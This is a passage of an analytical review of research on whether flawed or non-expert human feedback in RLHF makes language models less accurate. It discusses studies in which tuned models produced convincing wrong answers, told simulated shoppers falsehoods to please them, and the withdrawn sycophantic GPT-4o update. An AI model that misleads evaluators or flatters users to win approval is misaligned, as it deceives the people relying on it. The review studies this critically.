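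In another run, the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make errors more persuasive, and that flaws in the reward affect whether it does. The model rewarded for correctness often gave poor arguments for its answers to the reading questions, because the reward didn't encourage good ones, and readers often said they were unsure. A labeler who judged the model by its arguments would therefore have underrated it.

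### Short of time, not of training

Answering questions about a story takes no specialist knowledge, but these readers had three minutes for a 3,700-word passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They could check only part of it and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. A layperson judging an answer about simvastatin is in a similar position, because he can't use the available evidence and has to rely mostly on the argument. If training exploits judges' inability to check answers, the reason they can't check shouldn't matter much, so the result gives some grounds to expect the same effect with non-experts.

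This is only an inference, because Wen and colleagues did not compare participants of differing ability, which they list as a limitation. The analogy between hurried readers and non-experts could also mislead in either direction. Non-experts may be worse judges, since another fifteen minutes would have made the hurried readers competent, whereas half an hour of searching barely helped the non-experts on GPQA. Or they may be better judges, because they can at least consider everything in a short answer about a drug, while a hurried reader may never reach the relevant page.

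The programmers knew Python well and could run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the tuned model's wrong programs. This is a reason not to put too much weight on labelers' qualifications. If a task needs an hour, an expert who has only ten minutes may be no more reliable than a non-expert.

This experiment also did not directly test the effect of non-expert labelers. Labelers' lack of knowledge affects a model through the reward, but the participants here only judged the trained model's answers. The task-specific reward was based on judgements from people who had no time limit, and the general reward on judgements from anonymous visitors to a website. Only the programming rule was designed to imitate shallow checking. Wen and colleagues did not compare a model trained on experts' choices with one trained on non-experts' choices. The closest they came was a run with a perfect reward,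 which is considerably more accurate than an expert's judgement.

### Training without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may come from bugs. They reran the experiment's code on the reading task with the general reward. At first they got the published pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their tuned models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

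In the original study, the model's accuracy was about 52% before reinforcement learning and 50% after. A model that always answers "B" would score about the same if A and B are correct equally often, so it is doubtful that the model was answering questions about the stories at all.

Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code that prepared the passages, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to settle 86–88% of the questions. In most cases, then, the Llama 2 model could only guess and argue for its guess.

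The reward model had even less information. It scored the model's argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story, so it could not detect when the argument quoted a sentence that the story did not contain. This was true of both reward models on the reading task, and the task-specific one had also learned from examples without the story.

The critics complain that the paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly unfair, since an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being tuned, which did receive a fragment of it, so a reader would probably assume the table was abbreviated. The main text calls the training a standard RLHF pipeline, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to withhold evidence from both the model and the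 reward model.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and switched from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B because the older model could not hold the longest stories. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer, rather than choosing first and arguing for it afterwards, and told the reward model not to trust quotations that did not match the story. In the corrected experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

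This large reversal shows that a reward model fitted to general human preferences can push a model towards correct answers when its input includes the evidence. But the result settles less than the critics' summary suggests, because they repaired only one of the three runs, the one with the general reward on the reading task, and recruited no new participants. A model that is right 72% of the time can still be more persuasive than before when it is wrong, and nobody knows whether people would have accepted more of the repaired model's wrong answers.

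The repaired run also used a new model and new prompts, which complicates the comparison. To isolate the effect of the story, Chandna and colleagues ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the story cut and hidden as in the original code. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so seeing the full story accounts for most of the gain in the repaired run. But the original pattern, in which reward rises and accuracy falls, did not return. The missing text was evidently not enough to produce that pattern, and something about the older model or its prompts contributed to it. The critics' claim that the pattern was "entirely due" to the missing text is therefore stronger than their results support.

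They also defined the problem more strictly than the original paper did, looking for accuracy that fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. Accuracy did stay nearly flat in the version with the story hidden, but because there were no human participants, we can't tell whether the arguments became more convincing.

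The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, not bugs. People with little time can't check a long article for every answer they judge, the team argued, so a reward model without access to the article imitates realistic supervision, and earlier experiments had also used judges who could not see the full text. They added that many companies cut long texts during training because they lack the computing power to process them in full, and that the team had not used prompts or rewards designed to make the model deceive anyone.

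This is a fair defence of the reward model. Some labelers cannot check an answer, and a reward based only on how an argument sounds is a reasonable, if extreme, imitation of them. The critics point out that the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. Without such help, the reward model is closer to a layman who can judge an answer about a drug only by its tone than to an ordinary layman.

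The defence is much weaker for the model being tuned. To test whether training favours persuasion over truth, the model must be able to find the truth. If it has seen only a tenth of the story, it can't become much more accurate whatever the reward, and arguing better is almost the only way it can score higher. The worked example in the previous section showed the same risk for a model with no answers that were both polished and correct. Correctness did improve somewhat in the run with a perfect reward, perhaps because a model can learn which of two options is more plausible without reading the passage, but the room for improvement must have been small.

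The reading experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. When neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, reinforcement learning can produce wrong answers that hurried people accept much more often. The participants did accept these answers, whatever bugs the training code had. But the size of the increase, about 24 points, is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer trained on complete questions.

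The programming experiment holds up better. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubted that these flaws explain most of the programming result, but they did not rerun the experiment. The model could see most of the problems in full, and the reward was real, though incomplete, evidence of correctness. Approval still rose by 14 points with little gain in correctness. This experiment remains the better support for the third premise, though it relied on ten students and a reward rule written by the researchers, not a reward learned from labelers.

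### When the model has the facts

The warning against taking simvastatin with clarithromycin is very probably in a model's training text. The case that matters for non-expert labelers is therefore one in which the model has the relevant fact and the person judging its answer does not. Neither the original reading experiment nor the repaired version tested this. In the original, the model could not see most of the story and the reward model could not see any of it. In the repaired version, both had the whole story.

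Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, come closer to it with a simulated online shop. A customer asks an assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of the products' features. In different versions, the table showed that the cheapest of three products had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or did not show whether it had the feature. With 1,200 shopping scenarios in each version, the researchers compared what Llama-3-8B, a small open model, told customers before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

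| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature | Left it uncertain | Claimed the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature, before RLHF | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Has the feature, after RLHF | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Not stated, before RLHF | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| Not stated, after RLHF | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature, before RLHF | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
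| Lacks the feature, after RLHF | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

The three versions are equally common, so overall accuracy is the average of their shares of faithful answers. Calculated this way from the published figures, it fell from 71% before RLHF to 44% after. The tuned model claimed that the product had the feature almost regardless of the table, which made it more accurate when the claim was true and far less accurate otherwise. Customers liked it better, and more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating. The third premise clearly holds in this experiment. Tuning also reduced accuracy substantially, which it did not do in the reading and programming experiments.

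In the terms used earlier for lost expertise, the model retained its knowledge but did not express it. Liang and colleagues put the same questions to it in multiple-choice form, recorded the probability it assigned to each claim, and measured how closely these probabilities matched what it told customers. Their index is one minus the absolute correlation between the two, so 0 means the claims follow the probabilities exactly and 1 means the claims are unrelated to them. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and the probabilities changed much less than the claims did. A test in exam format could therefore miss the damage altogether.

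False claims became more common both when the table contradicted them and when it lacked the relevant information, but a statistical test showed a greater increase when the information was missing. If that pattern holds elsewhere, labelers who reward a confident yes would increase false claims most on questions where the model is uncertain.

Some answers misled customers without containing a false statement, for example by praising a product's good points and leaving out the bad one. Liang and colleagues used another language model to detect such answers and found them 57.8% more often after RLHF. The answers also became more harmful, lowering the value of what the customer got by 0.89 on the researchers' scale after tuning, compared with 0.49 before. A test that checks statements one at a time, as the automatic metric for biographies did, would rate these answers as fully accurate. The finding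 is less solid than the one about product features, because people asked to classify the same kinds of text had very low agreement with one another.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to medicine or law. The customer in the shop wants the cheap product to have the feature, so "yes" pleases him, and the tuning rewarded whatever pleased him at the time. A labeler who compares two answers about somebody else's medicines has less reason to prefer good news and usually has instructions. The effect was also much weaker outside the shop. On 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the rate of empty, evasive, misleading or unsupported language rose by 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop. The large effect may be mostly specific to the situation the model was trained on.

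The tuned models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which tried a remedy. Evaluators saw a simulated outcome of following the assistant's advice before they rated it. A shopper, for example, could discover that the television lacked the promised resolution. Models trained on these later ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction remained high. This supports the view that the damage came from what people could not see when they rated the advice, and is encouraging for fields where consequences appear quickly. But simulating a drug interaction would require the pharmacological knowledge that the labeler lacks.

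Liang and colleagues describe their results in terms of deception and belief. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies that describe models' faults in such human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases safety decisions on them. This caution applies more to the interpretation of Liang and colleagues' results than to the measurements. Their table of claims compares what the model told customers with what its prompt contained, and those figures hold whether or not "deception" is the right word for them.

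### Users' ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

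OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the tendency to flatter. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

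Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. No evaluation measured flattery specifically, but some of the experienced staff who test new models by talking to them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. A few experienced testers had noticed something that a larger number of users had not, though their experience was in how models behave, not in medicine or law.

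The case shows that training on user approval can reward the wrong behaviour in a commercial product, and that the developer's checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence about hired labelers, because users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and have no guidelines to follow. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice, and doubt only that the reading and programming experiments show how much training on labelers' feedback does so. The two kinds of feedback may differ less than this suggests. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which models agreed with users more after RLHF, possibly because the people who supplied the preferences also favoured agreeable answers.

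Neither of OpenAI's statements reports a loss of factual accuracy. The automated evaluations that looked good included tests of mathematics and programming, which suggests that the model did not get noticeably worse at either. But such tests seldom include a user who is already committed to the wrong answer. A patient who says she has always taken her antibiotics with her simvastatin and feels fine wants agreement, and an assistant tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings might agree with her even if it could still pass a pharmacology exam. OpenAI also tracked invented facts, but it then used those measurements mainly to follow overall progress, not to block releases, and it published none for this update.

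## Experiments that change who labels or how reliable the labels are

The experiments described so far trained models on flawed rewards, but none compared labelers who could check an answer with labelers who could not. Testing the argument's fourth premise, that the tuned model ends up less accurate, requires that comparison, because accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the labelers' knowledge.

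### The comparison that would settle it

A researcher could start with one model and a few thousand pharmacology questions with known answers. The model writes two answers to each question. Pharmacists and people with no medical training separately label every pair, with the same time limit and access to reference works. The researcher tunes one copy of the model on each group's labels, then uses an answer key to score the original model and both copies on new pharmacology questions. If the copy tuned on non-expert labels does worse than the original, tuning has made the model less accurate. If it does worse than the copy tuned on the pharmacists' labels, the labelers' lack of knowledge explains the difference.

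Both copies need the same amount of optimisation, but using the same β does not guarantee this. Random mistakes shrink the preferred answer's lead, so at the same β a model tuned on noisier labels stays closer to the reference model. A small loss of accuracy might then only mean that the labels were too weak to change the model much. The researcher should therefore repeat the tuning at several values of β, and also compare copies that have moved equally far from the reference model. The worked example with polished answers showed that a single setting could mislead.

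A third copy of the model would show whether shared mistakes do more harm than random ones. The researcher would tune it on the pharmacists' labels after reversing some at random, so that they agree with the answer key only as often as the non-experts' labels do. If the copy tuned on the non-experts' labels is less accurate than this one, the pattern of their mistakes matters as well as the number.

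The test should include ordinary questions that call for an answer in prose. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant still showed most of its knowledge on multiple-choice questions while it was telling customers falsehoods. The test also has to be large. If one copy is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the researcher needs about 1,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points (by the usual formula for paired comparisons, at the 5% significance level).

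### Labels that already exist

Searches of arXiv and the open web in October 2026 found no study that makes this comparison in a specialised field. The searches did not cover medical databases, so one may exist.

MultiPref, the dataset on which Cao and colleagues tested their method for estimating labelers' reliability, has been public since 2024 and contains much of the data needed for an experiment that changes who labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, it has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Anyone with a modest computing budget could tune one copy of a model on the specialists' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels, then test both on questions with known answers. The labelers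 also judged truthfulness separately from overall preference, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), so a researcher could check how often crowdworkers and specialists disagreed about what was true.

These papers used MultiPref for other purposes. *ResponseRank* drew one of the four labels at random for each pair, to imitate ordinary practice, and tested its reward models against the majority of all four. Its training and test labels therefore both mix the two groups of labelers. Cao and colleagues did not tune separate models on the two groups' labels either, and they reported win rates, not accuracy.

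MultiPref would also allow only a rough version of the experiment. Its prompts are general instructions, a graduate degree doesn't help with many of them, and about a quarter of the labels are ties. A null result could simply mean that too few pairs required specialised knowledge.

Other studies have used only one kind of labeler, either specialists or a crowd. *MentalHospital* (2026) used DPO to bring a model that assesses psychiatric consultations closer to specialists' judgements. *LLUMI* (2026) tuned a model that writes replies to people seeking mental-health support, using 675 pairs derived from a crowd's ratings of readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. Comparing the two results would not show the effect of labeler expertise, because the models, tasks and measures all differ.

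### Simulated experts and non-experts

Only simulations have isolated the effect of labeler expertise. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's experiment, a program learned two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk, from comparisons between short clips of its own behaviour. Four simulated teachers supplied the comparisons, each judging reliably in one region of the task and almost at random far from it. The researchers either chose a teacher at random for every comparison or always chose the one with the most expertise on that comparison. They measured success with each task's built-in score, which doesn't depend on the teachers' judgments.

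| Who judged each comparison | Score at balancing | Score at walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs. The difference for walking is far too large to be chance, but the balancing runs varied so much that five runs leave real doubt about whether that difference is due to chance.

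The effect is surprisingly large, given that these teachers make only random errors. A learner with a fixed budget may never collect enough comparisons to average out those errors. It also learns from clips of its own behaviour, so early mistakes affect what the teachers see next. Non-expert labeling may therefore be harmful even if the argument's second premise is false and non-experts share no errors.

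However, bad teaching in this experiment could only limit what the program learned, because the program began with no skill to lose. A language model that has learned pharmacology from its training text does have knowledge to lose, but we can't tell from the simulation whether it would. Daniels-Koch and Freedman add that in practice nobody could always choose the most expert teacher, because the algorithm can't directly observe people's expertise. They propose repeating the work with real specialists and with language.

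They also found a problem that would remain even if every teacher were an excellent specialist. When the two clips came from different regions of the task, none of the four teachers could judge the pair well. Choosing pairs of similar clips raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because the program often learned little from similar clips. A pool of labelers that includes pharmacists and lawyers, but nobody who is both, could have the same problem with a question about whether a hospital is liable for a drug interaction.

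Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, added labelers who are consistently wrong. Their method learns a trust value for each labeler along with the reward, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−trust × (r(A) − r(B))))

With positive trust, training moves the reward toward the labeler's choices, as usual. With zero trust, the formula gives 50% whatever the rewards are, so his choices have no influence. With negative trust, training moves the reward away from his choices, so a labeler who is always wrong provides useful information.

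An experiment tested this on simulated robots with four simulated labelers. When three were reliable and the fourth reversed every preference, a standard method that gives every labeler equal weight made almost no progress at sweeping an object into a hole. The method with trust values succeeded about 85% of the time, and a robot trained on the task's true score succeeded every time. When the fourth labeler answered at random instead, even the standard method learned the task.

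This design can't show whether shared errors are worse than random ones. A labeler who reverses every judgment is wrong about twice as often as one who guesses, so the two conditions differ in the amount of error. Each labeler also judged a separate set of pairs, so nobody else repeated the reversed labeler's mistakes. Under the standard method, his labels are much like random flips in a quarter of the data. By the earlier arithmetic, flips at that rate leave the preferred answer ahead, yet the standard method still failed. Together with the walking result, this suggests that the theory of random error, which assumes plentiful data, can be too optimistic about training in practice.

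Like the method of Cao and colleagues, this one cannot identify which group of labelers is right from the labels alone, and in practice it follows the majority. It found the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable labelers and one reversed, but in no run with one reliable labeler and three reversed.

If most labelers of drug questions were laymen who preferred the wrong answers, the method would give the pharmacists negative trust and count each of their correct choices as evidence for the opposite choice. It also gives each labeler a single trust value for all subjects. Hosseini and colleagues list trust that varies with the situation as future work.

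### Wrong labels and true accuracy

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, varied the reliability of labelers and measured the true accuracy of language models trained on their labels. They used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, to train the models to produce the letter a labeler had given for each multiple-choice question. One of the five question sets, PubMedQA, contains biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The others test everyday physical intuition (PIQA), school science (ARC and OpenBookQA) and riddles (RiddleSense).

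Three simulated labelers, each with a fixed chance of being right, divided the questions among themselves, so each question got one label. Their chances were 90%, 90% and 10% in one condition, 90%, 50% and 10% in another, and 90%, 10% and 10% in the worst. If they labeled equal shares, 63%, 50% and 37% of the labels were correct, respectively. The table shows the test accuracy of the largest model, Flan-T5 Large, when wrong labels were spread evenly across the wrong options.

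| Correct training labels | PIQA (2 options) | PubMedQA (3) | ARC (4) | OpenBookQA (4) | RiddleSense (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.8% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| 63% | 75.1% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.1% | 56.1% | 65.7% | 57.1% |
| 37% | 26.3% | 43.9% | 53.7% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

In the bottom row, the effect of wrong labels depends on how they are distributed among the options. In ARC, 63% of the labels are wrong, but they are split among three options at about 21% each, so the correct option still receives more labels than any other, and the model's accuracy falls by 11 points. PIQA has only one wrong option, which receives all the wrong labels, and the model then chooses it about three times in four.

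A model that had lost its knowledge would score about 50% on PIQA by guessing. To score 26%, it must usually be able to identify the right answer and then give the other one, so the labels changed its answers far more than its knowledge. The model almost certainly scored above 26% before training, since even guessing would have done better. This is probably the clearest case in which training on unreliable labels made a language model less accurate than it was before. For the other question sets, the table shows only the loss compared with training on perfect labels.

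On PubMedQA, the biomedical set, accuracy fell from 71% to 56% even when nearly two-thirds of the labels were correct, and to 44% in the worst condition. When the errors favoured one particular wrong option, accuracy in the worst condition fell to 36%. The same change hardly affected ARC (53.0% against 53.7%), although there too one wrong option now received more labels than the right one. The likely reason is that the favoured mistake was always the next option in order. PubMedQA's options are always yes, no and maybe, so the mistake follows a simple rule, such as answering "no" when the truth is "yes". In ARC, the next option could say anything, so the mistake has no pattern in its content and is hard for a model to learn. A layperson's mistakes about drugs probably do have such a pattern. A layperson might, for example, always accept that two doses are safe if taken a few hours apart.

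Ghiasvand and colleagues describe labelers who are right 10% of the time as near-random, which is misleading for PIQA. Its questions have two options, so these labelers pick the wrong one 90% of the time. The studies of lay readers found nothing so extreme, with average competence fairly close to 50%. Real non-experts may do as badly as 10% on particular questions, but it is hard to imagine a dataset in which most labelers do so on most questions. The training also differs from preference tuning, where labelers usually choose between two answers that a model has already written. Labelers who name an answer themselves can teach the model to say something it would almost never have said.

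The paper proposes a remedy that estimates each labeler's expertise while training the model. It defines expertise as the probability that a label follows the model's own prediction, and treats all other labels as uniform guesses. In the worst condition, this raised accuracy on PIQA from 26% to 76%, even though two of the three labelers were nearly always wrong. The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues could not have done this, because they follow the majority. Flan-T5's own predictions were presumably already somewhat accurate, which made the reliable labeler's choices easier to predict than the others'. On PubMedQA, the remedy recovered only half of the lost accuracy (57.7%, against 43.9% without it and 71.3% with perfect labels). Because the method relies on the model's prior knowledge, it may help least in fields where that knowledge is limited.

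The same paper also used labels from real crowdworkers, who had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The researchers combined the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed most. The medium-sized model reached 84.6% accuracy when trained on all their labels unchanged, 93.5% with the remedy, and 96.3% with the reference labels. Real human error thus lowered this model's accuracy by up to 12 points. In a similar task with three categories, the model was less accurate when trained on majority votes than on every label (66.6% against 70.8%). But recognising an insult takes no professional training, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a pool with many poor labelers.

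### Specialist labels and better reward models

Developers have also hired specialists on a large scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia with 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 labelers. Labelers needed a relevant degree for questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), work experience as software engineers for programming, and fluency for languages other than English. They could search the internet but not use language models. Three to five people labeled each comparison independently.

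The best reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best published results at the time. Both benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and JudgeBench draws its pairs from difficult evaluation sets, including programming problems.

The specialists cannot be credited with all ten points, because Wang and colleagues did not train a reward model on non-experts' labels for the same pairs. Their dataset also differs from earlier ones in its prompts, answers, size and quality control. STEM and programming make up only a third of the dataset, while 46% consists of general requests, for which the labelers needed no particular qualification.

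The quality control could even remove some of what specialists contribute. Of the three to five labels for each pair, the researchers kept the three that agreed most closely. This discards careless answers, but if only one of five specialists notices a wrong dose, his label is discarded too. After this filtering, agreement among the STEM labelers was 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect, practically the same as the 0.896 for general requests. These figures are little evidence of whether the labelers were right, since the filter had already removed most of the disagreement.

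A second project reached almost the same scores with a different method. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons and trained on 26 million of them. Human labelers had to check facts with a search engine and check code by having a language model run it. They could consult general or specialised language models, but could not leave the decision to them. Other language models then labeled similar comparisons, using the human-labeled ones as examples. The researchers trained the reward model on these machine labels and used the human labels to find its weaknesses. Later, models selected and labeled millions more comparisons without human help.

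One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues got nearly identical results using specialists and a model with 70 billion parameters. So a developer can get these scores without requiring labelers to have degrees, at least in the subjects the benchmarks cover, though neither covers medicine or law as such. The two projects may not be fully independent, because Liu and colleagues gathered comparisons from more than 40 public sources, some of which could contain specialists' labels.

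Liu and colleagues varied parts of their method and report that both the human labels and the protocol mattered. The protocol should help a non-expert who would otherwise judge without searching. But if that person misreads what they find, their label may become an example for the language models, which would then repeat the mistake in many similar comparisons.

### Crowd preferences and correctness as separate tests

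A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be poor at recognising correct answers. A benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations tests the two abilities separately, one on real human preferences and the other on answers whose correctness is unambiguous. Liu and colleagues give both scores for many models, including these:

| Model | Predicting human preferences | Recognising correct answers |
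|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (8B) | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| Skywork's earlier reward model (27B) | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o acting as a judge | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, based on Qwen3) | 70.6% | 75.1% |

Skywork's earlier model predicts people's choices better than OffsetBias does but is worse at recognising correct answers, so a developer who chose between them by agreement with people would have picked the less accurate one. The newest model leads on both tests, so the conflict isn't general. That model beats GPT-4o by 8 points on correctness but only 3 on human preferences, which suggests that careful curation improves the two by different amounts.

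Which test better predicts a language model's quality after tuning depends on how researchers measure quality. If they use public votes, a test of public preferences has an unfair advantage, because the voters in both cases may like the same well-written but wrong answers. Such a study would show how to make a model popular, but to learn which test predicts accuracy in medicine, researchers would have to check the tuned models' answers to medical questions against a key.

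### From the reward model to the tuned model

Reward model scores are indirect evidence, because users get their answers from the tuned language model. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which results on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, were weakly or even inversely related to performance in later use.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) directly compares language models trained with DPO and reward models, using labels far worse than any real labeler's. The researchers trained both on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical advice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned the higher probability to the harmful medical answer in 16% of test pairs before DPO and 69% after. A reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs preferred the harmful answer 99% of the time. Language models trained from Qwen3-8B still preferred the harmless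 answer in most pairs, in every field tested.

Looking only at the reward model would therefore have overestimated the damage. One possible reason is that DPO penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, while reward-model training has no such penalty. Improvements could be overestimated in the same way. If specialists' labels raise a reward model's accuracy by ten points, the tuned model's accuracy might rise by much less. The measure is also limited because it records only which of two prepared answers the language model assigns the higher probability, and the model might write neither of them when a patient asks.

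The damage also spread between fields. DPO on harmful medical preferences raised the share of harmful legal answers that Llama preferred from 15% to 70%, and DPO on harmful financial preferences raised the medical share from 16% to 62%. This somewhat supports the suspicion that labels from one subject can affect answers in another, even when labelers skip every question they feel unable to judge. But the training pairs consistently marked the harmful answer as better, whereas a layman's scattered mistakes about drugs would give a much weaker signal.

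With milder errors, the effect on a tuned model can be small. *Users as Annotators* (2025) ran DPO on two open models, with and without a filter meant to keep only labels from attentive users. Filtering raised 12 of the 16 benchmark scores, but no score changed by more than three points. This is one of the few experiments that vary label reliability and then test the tuned model on questions with definite answers, though it varies the labelers' attention rather than their knowledge.

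Developers can often improve labels without finding better-informed people. In *RLTHF* (2025), humans labeled only 6–7% of the comparisons and a language model labeled the rest. The combined labels were about as accurate as human labels for every comparison, and the models tuned on them did slightly better. The gain came from assigning the same kind of labeler to the comparisons where human judgement was most useful. Such filtering and targeting can deal with carelessness and wasted effort, but not with mistakes that all the labelers share.

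## Whether expert labelers, rubrics or automatic checks solve the problem

When non-experts share mistakes that no statistical correction can find, hiring experts solves the problem only if the cause is the labelers' lack of expertise. The form of the judgement may be partly to blame, because a single choice between two answers does not let a pharmacist record that one is more accurate and the other is easier to read.

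The choice of labeler makes some difference. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had physicians relabel 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3-Preference. Most of the original labels reflected the judgement of ordinary users. Three physicians judged each pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time (a calculation from these figures). They agreed with the original label less often, 60–64% of the time.

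We can roughly estimate accuracy from these figures by assuming that each pair has one better answer and that people's mistakes are independent. Physicians would then choose the better answer about 82% of the time, and the original labelers 66–72% of the time. If physicians share some mistakes, this overestimates their accuracy. The original labelers' judgments were useful on average, though there may be questions that most of them got wrong.

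### What clinicians' votes measure

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined the form of the judgement using only experts. Their data come from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers by 13 models. They also scored answers on several criteria from −2 (a severe failure, such as dangerous advice) to +2. The researchers focused on harmlessness and accuracy, and counted scores of −2 and −1 (a problem that could mislead) as failures.

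A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a preference score for each model. Five of the models in the published results also had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), and often failed. The table shows the other seven.

| Model | Preference score | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
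| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |

The most preferred model failed most often on both criteria. Its lead of 0.09 over Gemini 2.5 Flash means that clinicians would choose its answer about 52% of the time, yet it failed more than twice as often on harmlessness. The two least preferred models had no accuracy failures, though their wide confidence intervals suggest that few clinicians rated them for accuracy. Across the twelve models in the published results, preference scores and failure rates on harmlessness have a correlation of about −0.06, or practically none. (The paper gives −0.61, which its own table does not support.)

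However, the models answered different questions, because each specialty chose models relevant to its work. A model that received harder cases would fail more often without being worse. The same problem affects the comparison of specialties. Answers failed at least one of the two criteria 89.9% of the time for ECGs and 38.2% in pathology, but only 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. Reading an ECG means interpreting an image, while the endocrinology questions were short, with a median of 15 words. Still, a hospital choosing a model for its cardiologists would not see the ECG failures in an average over all specialties.

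Comparing each clinician's choice with the scores that clinician gave the same two answers avoids this problem. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 such comparisons. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower on accuracy in only 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0%. But the chosen answer scored no higher than the other on accuracy in 39.0% of comparisons and no higher on harmlessness in 46.0%. In 19.8%, it scored no higher on any safety-related criterion.

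When clinicians gave two answers different scores for accuracy, they chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time (61.0% of all cases, against 2.1% in which they chose the less accurate one). Training on such choices should therefore favour accuracy wherever clinicians notice a difference. Where they see none, the model learns something else from their choice, such as which answer is clearer. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one Elhassan and colleagues draw, that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

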